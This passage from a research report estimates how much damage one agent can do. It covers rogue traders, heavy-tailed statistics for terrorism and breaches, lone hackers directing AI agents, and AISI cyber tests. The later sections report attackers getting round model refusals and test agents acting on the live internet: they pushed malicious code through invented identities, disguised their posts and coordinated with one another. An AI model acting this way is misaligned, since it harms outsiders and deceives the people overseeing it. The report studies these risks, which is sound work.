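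The best official evidence of managers' tolerance of rule-breaking comes from UBS. Adoboli's desk broke its risk limits four times in less than a month in the summer of 2011. The FSA found that on one of those occasions his supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit while reminding it to ask permission before exceeding the limit again. The desk's revenue had risen from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011, and its managers had not asked how. Adoboli told the jury that colleagues knew about his hidden account and that managers had pushed him to take more risk.

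Kerviel's losses were also a clear warning to UBS, which reviewed its defences in 2008 and concluded that a rogue trader could not systematically exploit them over a long period. The reviewers suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded funds business, where Adoboli worked. In 2010 the bank decided this wasn't necessary because auditors had recently covered the desk.

Hamanaka is the weakest example of someone acting alone. The losses went back to the mid-1980s, when he worked under a more senior copper trader who was also making unauthorised trades. An American copper merchant also worked with him. Sumitomo said Hamanaka had forged his superiors' signatures, and the Tokyo court convicted him of forgery as well as fraud. But the company had given him wide authority over its copper business. When a broker complained in 1991 about a request for false paperwork, the company accepted Hamanaka's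 explanation. The US futures regulator treated his manipulation of the copper price as the company's own act, and Sumitomo paid about $150 million to settle the case in 1998.

As far as anyone has shown, Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli each chose their final bets themselves. But they could not have placed those bets if their employers had not kept funding their trades without checking them. The losses are therefore good evidence of what one agent can do inside a badly supervised firm, but much weaker evidence of what it could do inside a well-supervised one.

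### Why the financial system survived

Barings was the only one of the four firms to fail. It was by far the smallest, and its loss was more than twice its capital. Société Générale still expected a 2007 profit of €947 million after deducting its €4.9 billion loss, and it raised €5.5 billion from shareholders soon afterwards. It also got a €2.2 billion tax rebate on the loss, so French taxpayers bore part of the cost. UBS reported a profit for the quarter in which it lost the $2.3 billion, and the FSA found that no clients or other outsiders lost money.

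The British government refused to rescue Barings with public money. The Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1 and put in £660 million. Barings shareholders, including a charity that owned most of the shares, lost their investment. The collapse had little effect on American and European markets, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported.

The Singapore exchange had a more dangerous few days. An exchange's clearing house guarantees trades and relies on deposits from its member firms, and some American members feared that the exchange would use their deposits to cover Barings' losses. When it doubled the margin on Nikkei futures, they threatened not to pay it. Kuprianov describes how, just before trading opened, the head of the US futures regulator persuaded Singapore's financial authority to promise that the members' money was safe. The members then paid. Barings' own deposits turned out to cover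 the cost of closing its positions there, but some of Barings' customers waited more than three weeks to get their money back.

Société Générale's selling coincided with a sharp fall in European shares and an emergency interest-rate cut by the US Federal Reserve, so some people suspected Kerviel had caused both. The bank's trades probably made up no more than about 5% of the activity in the main European index over those days. The Federal Reserve said it had not known about the trades. The selling may have made the fall somewhat worse but is unlikely to have been the main cause.

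The wider damage was limited because shareholders bore most of the losses and much of the money went to other traders. Other institutions were also healthy enough to step in, which might not have been true in the autumn of 2008. Hamanaka did more direct harm to outsiders than the other three, because manufacturers had to pay more for copper while he held the price up.

### Madoff's slower fraud

Bernard Madoff's fraud was larger than any of these, but it is a poor example of what one person can do in a short time. Madoff, a New York investment manager, used some clients' deposits to pay other clients' withdrawals, and sent out statements showing profits he had never made. When he confessed in December 2008, the statements showed a total of about $65 billion, but clients had lost roughly $17 billion to $20 billion of the money they had put in.

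Madoff said he began his fraud in the early 1990s, though investigators think he started earlier. Even if he was right, the loss averages little more than $1 billion a year, whereas Kerviel lost several times that in a month. A trader can multiply a loss by borrowing, but Madoff could lose only what clients gave him, and he needed many years to win their trust. He also needed staff to produce the false records. A jury convicted five of his former employees in 2014, and others, including his brother, pleaded guilty.

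## What the spread of past outcomes says about the worst case

Most kinds of harm by one person have a largest known case. For example, one pilot probably killed 217 people on EgyptAir 990, and Jérôme Kerviel lost his bank €4.9 billion. These are only the largest outcomes so far, so one agent could do more damage. How much worse a later case could be depends partly on how widely the outcomes vary.

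### Why a record is not a ceiling

If researchers have recorded 1,000 attacks and the conditions that produce attacks stay the same, there is an even chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will be worse than any so far. This is because the worst of all 2,000 is equally likely to be in the first 1,000 or the second, whatever the spread of outcomes. A long list of cases makes it unlikely that the next attack will be the worst yet, but it doesn't make it unlikely that some later attack will be.

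The spread determines how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. A new record usually beats the old one only slightly if outcomes follow a bell curve, but it can easily be several times larger if they have a heavy tail.

A maximum estimated from past outcomes can be far too low, as happened with data breaches. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) used breaches since 2000 to estimate that the largest breach then possible was about 200 million records, and projected that this maximum would grow by half over the next five years. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) reports that breaches of more than a billion records had already occurred, and puts the maximum in the tens of billions. Hackers had taken data on 3 billion Yahoo accounts in 2013, before the first estimate, but the company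 did not disclose the theft until December 2016 and at first put it at 1 billion accounts.

### Heavy tails and the power law

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) explains heavy tails using human heights, which roughly follow a bell curve. If Americans' heights instead followed a power law with about the same average, nearly 60,000 of them would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

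A power law is a simple formula for a heavy tail. It applies only to events above some minimum size, m. Among those events, the share that are at least as large as x is:

(x ÷ m)^−(α − 1)

The share therefore falls as x to the power of minus (α − 1). A smaller α means a heavier tail, so large events are more common relative to small ones.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch fitted this formula to terrorist attacks since 1968. Their data include 9,101 attacks that killed somebody, with a mean of 4.35 deaths. The largest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people, more than 600 times the mean. For the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths, a power law with an α of about 2.38 fitted well.

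With that α, about 4% (10^−1.38) of attacks that kill at least 20 people kill at least 200. The ratio is the same for every tenfold increase in size above the minimum, so about 4% of attacks that kill at least 200 kill at least 2,000. The formula also implies that an attack that breaks the record has about a 38% chance of at least doubling it.

In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) give an α of 1.93 for international attacks, in which the attacker and the target came from different countries. At that value, an event ten times larger is about 12% as frequent, almost three times the figure for all attacks.

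When α is below 2, the fitted model has no finite mean. Attacks can be sorted into brackets, each covering sizes ten times larger than the one before. If α is 2.38, each bracket has about 4% as many attacks as the previous one, but each attack kills about ten times as many people, so the bracket adds about 42% as many deaths. These additions shrink quickly enough that the total stays finite. If α is 1.93, each bracket adds about 17% more deaths than the one before, so the total grows without limit.

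With a tail this heavy, the average of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. The average tends to rise as the list of attacks gets longer, and one new case can change it a great deal. This is true even though any real list has an average and no attack can kill more people than exist.

### The chance of an attack as large as 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard asked how surprising the New York attack was, given the other attacks in their database, which contains 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The New York attack killed 2,749 people, and the next deadliest, a 2007 truck bombing in Iraq, killed about 500. Under a power law with an α of about 2.4, the chance of a gap that wide between the two largest events is roughly one in ten. Clauset and Woodard also removed the New York attack, fitted curves to the rest, and calculated the chance that at least one attack in that period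 would kill 2,749 people or more.

They also give a simplified version of the calculation. The database contains 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths. If α is 2.4, the chance that a given one of these kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749 ÷ 10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The chance that at least one of the 994 is that large is about 32%.

For their main estimates, they redrew the list of attacks at random 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time, to measure how much the results depended on which attacks happened to occur. They also tried two other heavy-tailed curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, which eventually fall faster than a power law.

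| Fitted curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, minimum size estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, minimum size fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard's headline range of 11–35% covers only their best estimates, but the intervals around those estimates run from 6% to 67%. The data don't clearly favour any of the three types of curve. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch had earlier rejected the log-normal, but the later result seems more reliable because Clauset and Woodard compared the curves directly with one another.

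The power-law estimate also depends on the data. It rises to 53%, with an interval of 12–85%, using the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly. For attacks in rich countries alone, it is about 3% when the minimum attack size for the fit is estimated from the data, but about 23% when the minimum is set at 10 deaths.

The fit to the Global Terrorism Database is also poorer, perhaps because many of its death tolls are round numbers such as 100 or 200. Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019) similarly warn in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* that the way people compile conflict data can make a power law look wrong when it isn't.

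Clauset and Woodard conclude that the attack was not a statistical fluke. This seems right, because none of their worldwide estimates is close to zero. But the exact probability is very uncertain, and estimates for an attack ten times larger would be even less certain.

Forecasts based on these fits have not been tested rigorously. Dumé (2005), in *Global terrorism follows a power law*, reported that an attack comparable to 11 September could happen within seven years, but none happened. Clauset and Woodard gave a 19–46% chance of one between 2012 and 2021 if attacks continued at their 2007 rate. No single terrorist attack in that decade killed as many people, but this is weak evidence against their forecast, which had made that the more likely outcome.

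### Whether the fits apply to people acting alone

Groups carried out most of the attacks behind these fits. Naked Capitalism's *The “Lone Wolf” Terror Trap* (2015) cites the terrorism researcher Ramon Spaaij, who identified 198 attacks by 88 lone actors between 1968 and 2010, or 1.8% of the 11,235 terrorist incidents on record. If lone attacks are such a small share, their outcomes could be spread quite differently without noticeably changing the overall fit.

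One proposed explanation of the power law depends entirely on groups. Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, analyse a model in which terrorist cells merge at random and sometimes break up into individuals. They assume that an attack's death toll is proportional to the size of the cell that carries it out. Over time, the model produces a few large cells and many small ones, and the death tolls follow a power law with an α of 2.5.

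That number fits the data quite well. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* reports values around 2.5 for events within nine modern wars and for global terrorism. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* claims that several studies of newer conflicts and datasets have confirmed the prediction.

If this explanation is right, it gives no reason to expect a heavy tail among lone actors. A lone actor is a cell of one, so differences in cell size can't explain why some lone actors kill many more people than others. The predicted power law also applies only to large cells.

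The explanation is open to doubt, however. Clauset and Wiegel call its assumptions strong and possibly unrealistic. Clauset and Woodard report that the power law does not seem to depend on the size of the organisation, and *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* found about the same heavy tail for new groups as for experienced ones. These findings are some evidence against a model in which the number of attackers determines the number of deaths, though a large organisation can still attack with small cells.

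Clauset, Young and Gleditsch suggest an explanation that doesn't depend on groups. They assume that the potential death toll of a plot grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance that the plot survives falls exponentially. For example, if each extra month doubles the potential deaths but halves the number of surviving plots, attacks twice as deadly will be half as common, which is a power law with an α of 2.

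One person could plan this way, but the deadliest lone attacks don't fit the pattern well. The Happy Land arsonist hardly prepared at all, yet he killed more people than Anders Breivik did.

Mass shootings in the United States are the closest thing to a record of harm by lone actors for which a statistical distribution has been fitted to the worst outcomes. *The Nature, Trends, Correlates, and Prevention of Mass Public Shootings in America* (Fox, 2021) counts 165 shootings between 1976 and 2020 that killed at least four victims in public, excluding those linked to other crimes such as robbery. In 161 of them, the shooter acted alone.

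*Forecasting the Severity of Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (Duwe, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) used 156 of these shootings to estimate a 35% chance of another as deadly as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting before 2040. The 90% interval was 8–72%, and the estimate varied substantially with the curve and other settings. Fox gives 30% for the same forecast, a small difference compared with the width of the interval.

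Death tolls from lone gunmen may have a thinner tail than those from terrorists in general. If Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's α applied to all 165 shootings, about seven of them would have killed at least 40 people. Only two did, in Orlando and Las Vegas. This comparison is crude, because their fit starts at 12 deaths and two is a very small count. Still, a thinner tail would make sense, since one gunman can fire at only a limited number of people before he stops or somebody stops him.

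Pilots don't have that limit, so the tail of a distribution fitted to all lone killers would depend heavily on how many of them controlled something like an aircraft.

The fits to data breaches probably apply better to lone hackers. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an α of about 1.7 for the number of people whose records a breach exposed. With that α, a breach ten times larger is about 20% as frequent, and the fitted model has no finite mean. Wheatley and colleagues found that the tail became even heavier between 2007 and 2015, but their model caps the size of a breach, so its mean is finite.

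Breach data also mix lone hackers with groups, dishonest employees and accidents. But Maillart and Sornette explain the heavy tail mainly by the sizes of the organisations that hold the data, and don't refer to the number of attackers. In the PowerSchool and Vastaamo thefts, too, the number of victims differed because the companies held different numbers of records.

Analysts commonly fit heavy-tailed curves to banks' operational losses too. These losses include unauthorised trading, but also errors, lawsuits and frauds by outsiders, so a curve fitted to all of them would be a poor guide to how much one trader can lose. The size of the position the trader can build and how far prices might move are better guides.

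### Extending the curve beyond the data

A power law has no maximum, so it gives a probability even for events far larger than any in the data. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* applies one to chemical and biological attacks, assuming that attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Under this assumption, a given attack has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of killing more than 5 billion people.

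The paper calls this a "naive" extrapolation, and the number deserves very little weight. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found the same slope for these weapons, but from only 19 attacks, and they counted injuries as well as deaths. They also warn that the casualty figure for the largest attack is erroneously high. Moving the slope from one standard error below the estimate to one above it changes the answer by a factor of more than 7,000. Historical records can't be used to correct the estimate either, because an attack that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it.

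Extrapolation can also fail at much smaller sizes. A crash ten times as deadly as EgyptAir 990 would kill about 2,200 people, more than any airliner can hold, so a pilot could kill that many only by hitting a crowded building or similar target. The chance of such a crash depends on what the aircraft can reach and who could stop it. A curve fitted to earlier crashes contains hardly any information about either.

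### What the record leaves out

Failed attempts are the largest group of missing cases. Fox's team found 194 mass public shootings that were planned but averted between 1999 and 2019, more than the 165 completed over 45 years. *Forecasting the future of American mass shootings with Bayesian agent-based model calibration* estimates from a simulation that only 10–40% of motivated attackers would obtain any weapon. This suggests that many would-be attackers never get far enough to appear in any data.

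Leaving out failed attempts makes the typical attempt look more harmful than it is and overstates the chance that an attempt ends in disaster, but it doesn't change the size of the largest known case.

The spread of past outcomes may make the worst case look too mild, because some of the stopped plots could have done more damage than any that succeeded. Clauset and Woodard point out that their probabilities reflect past prevention efforts. The same plots would presumably do more harm against weaker defences.

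Databases also miss small completed attacks, especially in countries that get less news coverage. In Fox's comparison, 76% of American mass public shootings killed six people or fewer, but only 40% of those recorded elsewhere did. Leaving out small attacks raises the average death toll and makes the tail look heavier. Lists of famous cases leave out even more of them.

The α of 1.93 for international attacks may have this bias because it comes from records before 1998, which contain few domestic attacks. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found that α rose from about 2 to about 2.5 once the database included more domestic attacks, and they suspect that gaps in the earlier records had made large attacks look too common. International attacks may really have a heavier tail, but the 12% ratio is less trustworthy than the 4% one.

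Allowing for undetected cases can raise the estimate of the worst case, because the largest known theft may not be the largest that has happened. Few mass killings go unnoticed, but frauds and data thefts can stay hidden for years, as Yasuo Hamanaka's copper losses did for about a decade.

The record also covers only people who had both the wish and the ability to do harm. A later section considers whether AI instances would have both more often.

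Amplifiers change, so an old record can understate or overstate the damage one person could do now. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* found that the largest breaches had been growing significantly faster than smaller ones, so older breaches understate what a thief could take now. Automatic software updates close the flaws that worms like Robert Morris's need, so old worms probably overstate the damage a similar worm could do now. But updates are also an amplifier, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed.

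## Lone hackers who hand the work to AI agents

Since 2025, some lone hackers have used AI agents, which Robert Morris and the author of ILOVEYOU did not have. With only brief instructions from a person, these agents can look for weaknesses in a victim's computers, write the code to exploit them and search whatever they find. These cases allow a rough comparison with the earlier ones, because one person still decides to attack but now has far more skilled labour than one human can supply. The next section covers agents that broke into systems when nobody had told them to.

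The comparison with earlier hackers is rough because the people and their targets differed, as well as who did the work. Nobody knows what the hackers who used agents would have achieved without them. The earlier hackers are also among the most damaging on record, while the recent ones are those that investigators happened to find.

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products and gain customers when attacks sound alarming. For example, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) says that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and advertises Google's defensive product.

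### The main cases

Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, described one of the first cases in August 2025. A criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. That December, somebody began breaking into Mexican government agencies with Claude Code and an OpenAI model. The firm Gambit Security blames a single attacker, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

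More cases followed in 2026. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who left his working files on a server he had broken into. ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) summarises a three-day intrusion into a company's cloud systems, which the security firm Sygnia investigated. Google's September *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers a theft of login details. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the security firm Acronis found one operator running 12 agents.

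The two largest campaigns by number of companies both hit online shops in the autumn. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructed one for Gambit from the attacker's server. Snorre Fagerland (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, found the other for the security company NorForge by searching for attackers' control panels that anyone could open.

| Case | Operator's skill | Time taken | Cost | Organisations reached | Confirmed harm |
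|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion case, Anthropic | Unknown | About a month | Unknown | At least 17 | Stolen data, ransom demands |
| Mexican agencies, Gambit | Unknown | About seven weeks | Unknown | 9 | Hundreds of millions of records stolen, by Gambit's count |
| Captured logs, OALABS | Low | Unknown | Unknown | At least 14 | Break-ins, no known profit |
| Cloud intrusion, Sygnia | Unknown | 72 hours | Unknown | 1 | Break-in and extortion |
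| Login theft, Google | Unknown | Under six hours, after the break-in | Unknown | 1 | Thousands of logins for other services stolen |
| Twelve agents, Acronis | Able to build a complex system | Unknown | Unknown | Hundreds targeted, several breached | Medical and personal data stolen |
| Online shops, Gambit | Some knowledge, judging by the prompts | Six days of a campaign that began in July | $12,000–18,000 for the whole campaign | At least 27 breached | Over 600,000 payment cards stolen, some data deleted |
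| Online shops, NorForge | Unknown | About three weeks | About $5,000 | Over 1,200 targeted, over 100 breached | Break-ins; data theft not established |

### More targets for one person

The biggest change is that one person can attack many more separate organisations. Aleksanteri Kivimäki, who stole therapy records, and Matthew Lane, who stole school records, each did most of their damage through one company. Fagerland's Chinese-speaking operator targeted more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks, using instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*.

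Worms reached more machines than this, but only machines with the same flaw. Sela found that the agents chose how to attack each shop as they went along, so the attacks were mostly different. A single patch, which can stop a worm everywhere, would therefore stop only some of these attacks.

Gambit's operator typed 1,951 prompts to the agent that ran the campaign, only a few per target. In late August another of his tools did 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours, so it examined about three websites at a time. In the NorForge campaign, successful attacks took about 23 hours each. A hundred of them add up to 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, without counting the failures.

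Most attempts failed. In the NorForge campaign, the agents got into about 8% of the websites. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* summarises research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on an earlier campaign with a lower success rate, in which an operator sent an agent against about 460 targets. The agent's own attempts mostly failed, and the campaign had 14 confirmed successes. An operator whose agents work cheaply and unattended has much less reason to give up at that rate than a human hacker might.

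### The cost of an intrusion

Gambit's figure of $25 a company comes from the operator's own review of 101 scans, which cost $25.46 on average and between $3.13 and $79.31 each. @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担* points out that the figure covers the scan but not the work that followed a break-in.

A successful intrusion probably cost more. The operator spent about $7,000 on AI models in the four weeks to 25 August, and Sela estimates $12,000 to $18,000 for the whole seven weeks, which implies roughly $240 to $520 a day in September. If spending over the six days from 10 to 15 September was typical, breaching each of the 27 companies cost about $50 to $120.

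NorForge's $50 per break-in is the same kind of estimate, about $5,000 divided by about 100 break-ins. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* notes that NorForge had no actual usage data and that the figure excludes the other costs of running the operation. The agents were still cheap by any reasonable estimate, since 23 hours of a person's time would cost $460 even at $20 an hour.

Some attackers use their victims' AI accounts instead of paying for their own. Google's investigators dealt with several such break-ins in 2026. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports charges above $100,000 in a day and $1 million in the worst cases. Money seems unlikely to limit how many ordinary websites one criminal can attack.

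### Speed and skill

The attacker in Sygnia's case needed 72 hours for work that would normally take one person several weeks, according to ThaiCERT. Unit 42 describes another intrusion that took less than 10 hours and had an impact that would normally take several teams of professional testers about two weeks. Both comparisons are expert judgements, since nobody had people repeat the attacks without AI. In the Unit 42 case, the evidence for AI comes partly from the attacker's own claim during extortion negotiations, when he had reasons to exaggerate.

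Weak defences helped too. The victim in Sygnia's case had gaps in its monitoring and identity controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*. Google's figure of under six hours leaves out part of the attack, because the attacker had already broken into the victim's cloud systems before setting up the agents that collected the logins (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026).

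The best evidence that agents reduce the skill an attacker needs comes from OALABS, because its researchers recovered more than 1,000 of one attacker's sessions and could read what he typed. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes their finding that he often gave "vague, low-skill prompts" and left Claude to work out the rest. He still got into at least 14 companies, but he seems not to have known what to do next. He looked into stealing bitcoin and selling his access to other criminals, and the researchers found no confirmed profit.

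The FBI, which has no product to sell, reached a similar view. In November 2026 it warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an openly available agent system, since at least August, and that the system let people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

Refusals by commercial models slow these attackers and sometimes lower the quality of their work, but they don't reliably limit what an attacker can do. The operator Acronis described could get commercial models to help build his system, but they resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness, so he turned to weaker models on hardware he rented, Cybernews reports. Newer Anthropic models also refused to work for the operator Gambit described. Both campaigns went ahead despite the refusals. *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying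 files worth stealing* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes another case, in which Claude stopped work because nobody had confirmed that the operator was allowed to test a live system, but later complied.

### How many hackers there were

Gambit and NorForge may have found the same person. In both cases, the operator wrote in Chinese, attacked online shops, and used an agent system called Cairn with DeepSeek and Anthropic models. Gambit said on 22 September that the operator it had found was still active, and the campaign NorForge found began three days later.

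But neither company has publicly linked the two, and Reuters treats them as separate cases. Cairn is free to download, and Snorre Fagerland found more than 20 panels that were probably malicious. He started looking because of Gambit's report, so he could be expected to find similar attacks. The aims may also have differed. Gambit's operator was already stealing card details, while NorForge's seems to have wanted to keep access to shops and payment systems for later use. The evidence fits either one hacker or two. If there was only one, the table describes fewer people, but the number of companies breached changes little.

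Each campaign may also have been the work of more than one person. Reuters describes a single Chinese-speaking hacker, but Fagerland's own report calls the operation behind 14 of the panels a "group". Nobody has publicly identified either operator. A single server or a consistent style of prompt suggests one person, but two people could use the same server and write similar prompts.

VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a later case, in which a single operator ran 66 operations in 16 days against governments and companies and reached 48 systems. If he was following orders from the Chinese state, he doesn't count as a lone actor.

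Many of these people were careless, which is how investigators found them. The operators in the VULONE, Acronis and NorForge cases had each left a server or control panel open to anyone on the internet. Attackers who secure their servers are probably missing from the record, and some of them may be more capable.

### How much harm they did

One of these thefts involved more records than any by the lone hackers described earlier. Gambit says the Mexican attacker took "hundreds of millions of citizen records", TechRadar reports. Lane's theft from PowerSchool covered about 70 million people. Mexico has about 130 million people, so many of them must appear in the Mexican data more than once, and the count comes only from Gambit, a security company. Even so, the theft may well have affected more people than Lane's.

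The known financial losses are much smaller than in the largest earlier cases. Таралеж's *Хакер използва AI, за да проникне в десетки организации за пет дни*, which relays a Forbes report on Gambit's retail case, reports 618,000 stolen cards and says nobody has established whether anyone used them. If criminals charged $100 to every card, the loss would be about $62 million, a little less than the value at the time of the bitcoin stolen from Bitfinex in 2016. That figure is a guess, and banks would probably block many of the cards first. In Sygnia's case, OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* says the extortion worked, while ThaiCERT mentions only an attempt.

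Some of the more than 100 breaches in NorForge's total seem to have done little harm. Deere, the farm equipment maker, told Reuters it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attack had affected only a separate website with product support information.

The agents destroyed some data, partly by mistake. At a bicycle retailer, an agent was supposed to delete its own working tables after the theft. It deleted too much, including backups the company's staff had made, and 180 database tables were lost, @IT reports. Gambit also found instructions to erase a shop's original data after copying it. At an Australian energy utility, Claude accidentally made a firewall unreachable while changing its settings. The operator there probably worked with a ransomware group, so the case is only partly relevant to lone hackers. The destruction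 in all these cases was far smaller than what NotPetya caused.

These hackers mostly wanted money, and destroying a shop's systems would have ended the thefts, so the lack of large-scale destruction is weak evidence that they couldn't have caused it.

There is little evidence of lasting control either. The operator Gambit described planted code that copies customers' card details as they pay. Gambit confirmed it at 19 companies, according to @IT, and some of it was still running when Gambit published. Cloudflare, an internet company whose services he used, began shutting down his servers, but he quickly set up new ones, according to Таралеж. He could keep his campaign going for weeks, but that doesn't show he could keep control of any one victim after it noticed the intrusion.

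The totals also overstate what a single AI instance did. The NorForge campaign needed over 1,100 projects, and Cairn can put several agents on each. A project typically ended with access to one company's website or with nothing.

### Whether one person now equals a team

Acronis's researchers think one person with rented hardware and free tools can now run a campaign that used to need a full team. Fagerland told Reuters that he used to assume hackers' agents would need at least some supervision, but that the technology has advanced and they no longer do.

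Google's position in September sounded more cautious. It had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline on real targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. In the login theft, a person had written the prompt and the agents' instructions. This is consistent with Acronis's account, because a person can direct agents that still do most of the work. The operator Acronis described acted much like a manager, passing work between his agents because they did not communicate with one another.

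Google has since reported a more autonomous system, exploit_agent, in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for November 2026. Google found it on an exposed server alongside data stolen from victims. The system compared versions of popular web software to find newly fixed flaws, then wrote and launched attacks on sites that had not yet installed the fix. According to Help Net Security, Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both steps "without a human in the loop".

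Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, goes further than the evidence. Google's finding covers discovering and exploiting flaws, which Google distinguished from an attack that is autonomous at every stage, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. Somebody also had to build the system and give it a purpose. The September statement is still out of date on finding and exploiting flaws, the part of an attack that used to need the most technical skill.

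eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* is more sceptical, concluding from another Gambit investigation that agents mainly help people who are already skilled at hacking. It describes the near-term threat as experienced criminals using agents to cut out slow manual steps, not agents replacing the criminals. That may describe those extortionists well, but it fits the OALABS case badly, since that attacker had little skill and got into twice as many companies.

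The claim that one person can now do a team's work seems right for breaking into ordinary company websites. The NorForge campaign is the best evidence, because Reuters independently identified victims and several confirmed an attack. The claim is much less convincing for the other things a good criminal team does, such as selling what it stole, checking its work and avoiding notice. The OALABS attacker had access to 14 companies and apparently earned nothing from it, and Gambit's agents deleted data by accident. Google says the current tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects them to become stealthier.

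## What AI agents have done in tests and in unplanned incidents

In the campaigns described so far, a person decided to attack and agents did most of the work. The agents' skill is hard to judge from these cases because the victims' defences varied and investigators saw only part of what happened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured such skill under controlled conditions. Agents have also broken into real organisations without being told to, mostly during tests like AISI's.

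### A simulated attack that would take a person 20 hours

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, taking over the network requires a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human an estimated 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. The agent has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from one machine to another.

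In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

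With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of progress. It involves the kind of systems that run industrial equipment, and no model had completed it until the newer Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. In a July test by AISI, a model whose weights anyone can download did about as well on the simulated networks as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Restricting access to the best models may therefore delay the spread of these skills by only a few months.

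AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The results show that one agent can do work that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI did not publish how long the successful attempts took, so the results do not show whether an agent can do the work faster than a person.

The simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. The agents started with access to the network, faced no defenders or defensive software, and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

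### Tests that reached real people and companies

In July 2026 AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks when some of the agents started acting against real people. AISI had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

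These rates are less informative than they look, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent that kept trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when somebody challenged it, but the maintainer refused the code.

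The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI noticed it on the last day, when its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. But some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions.

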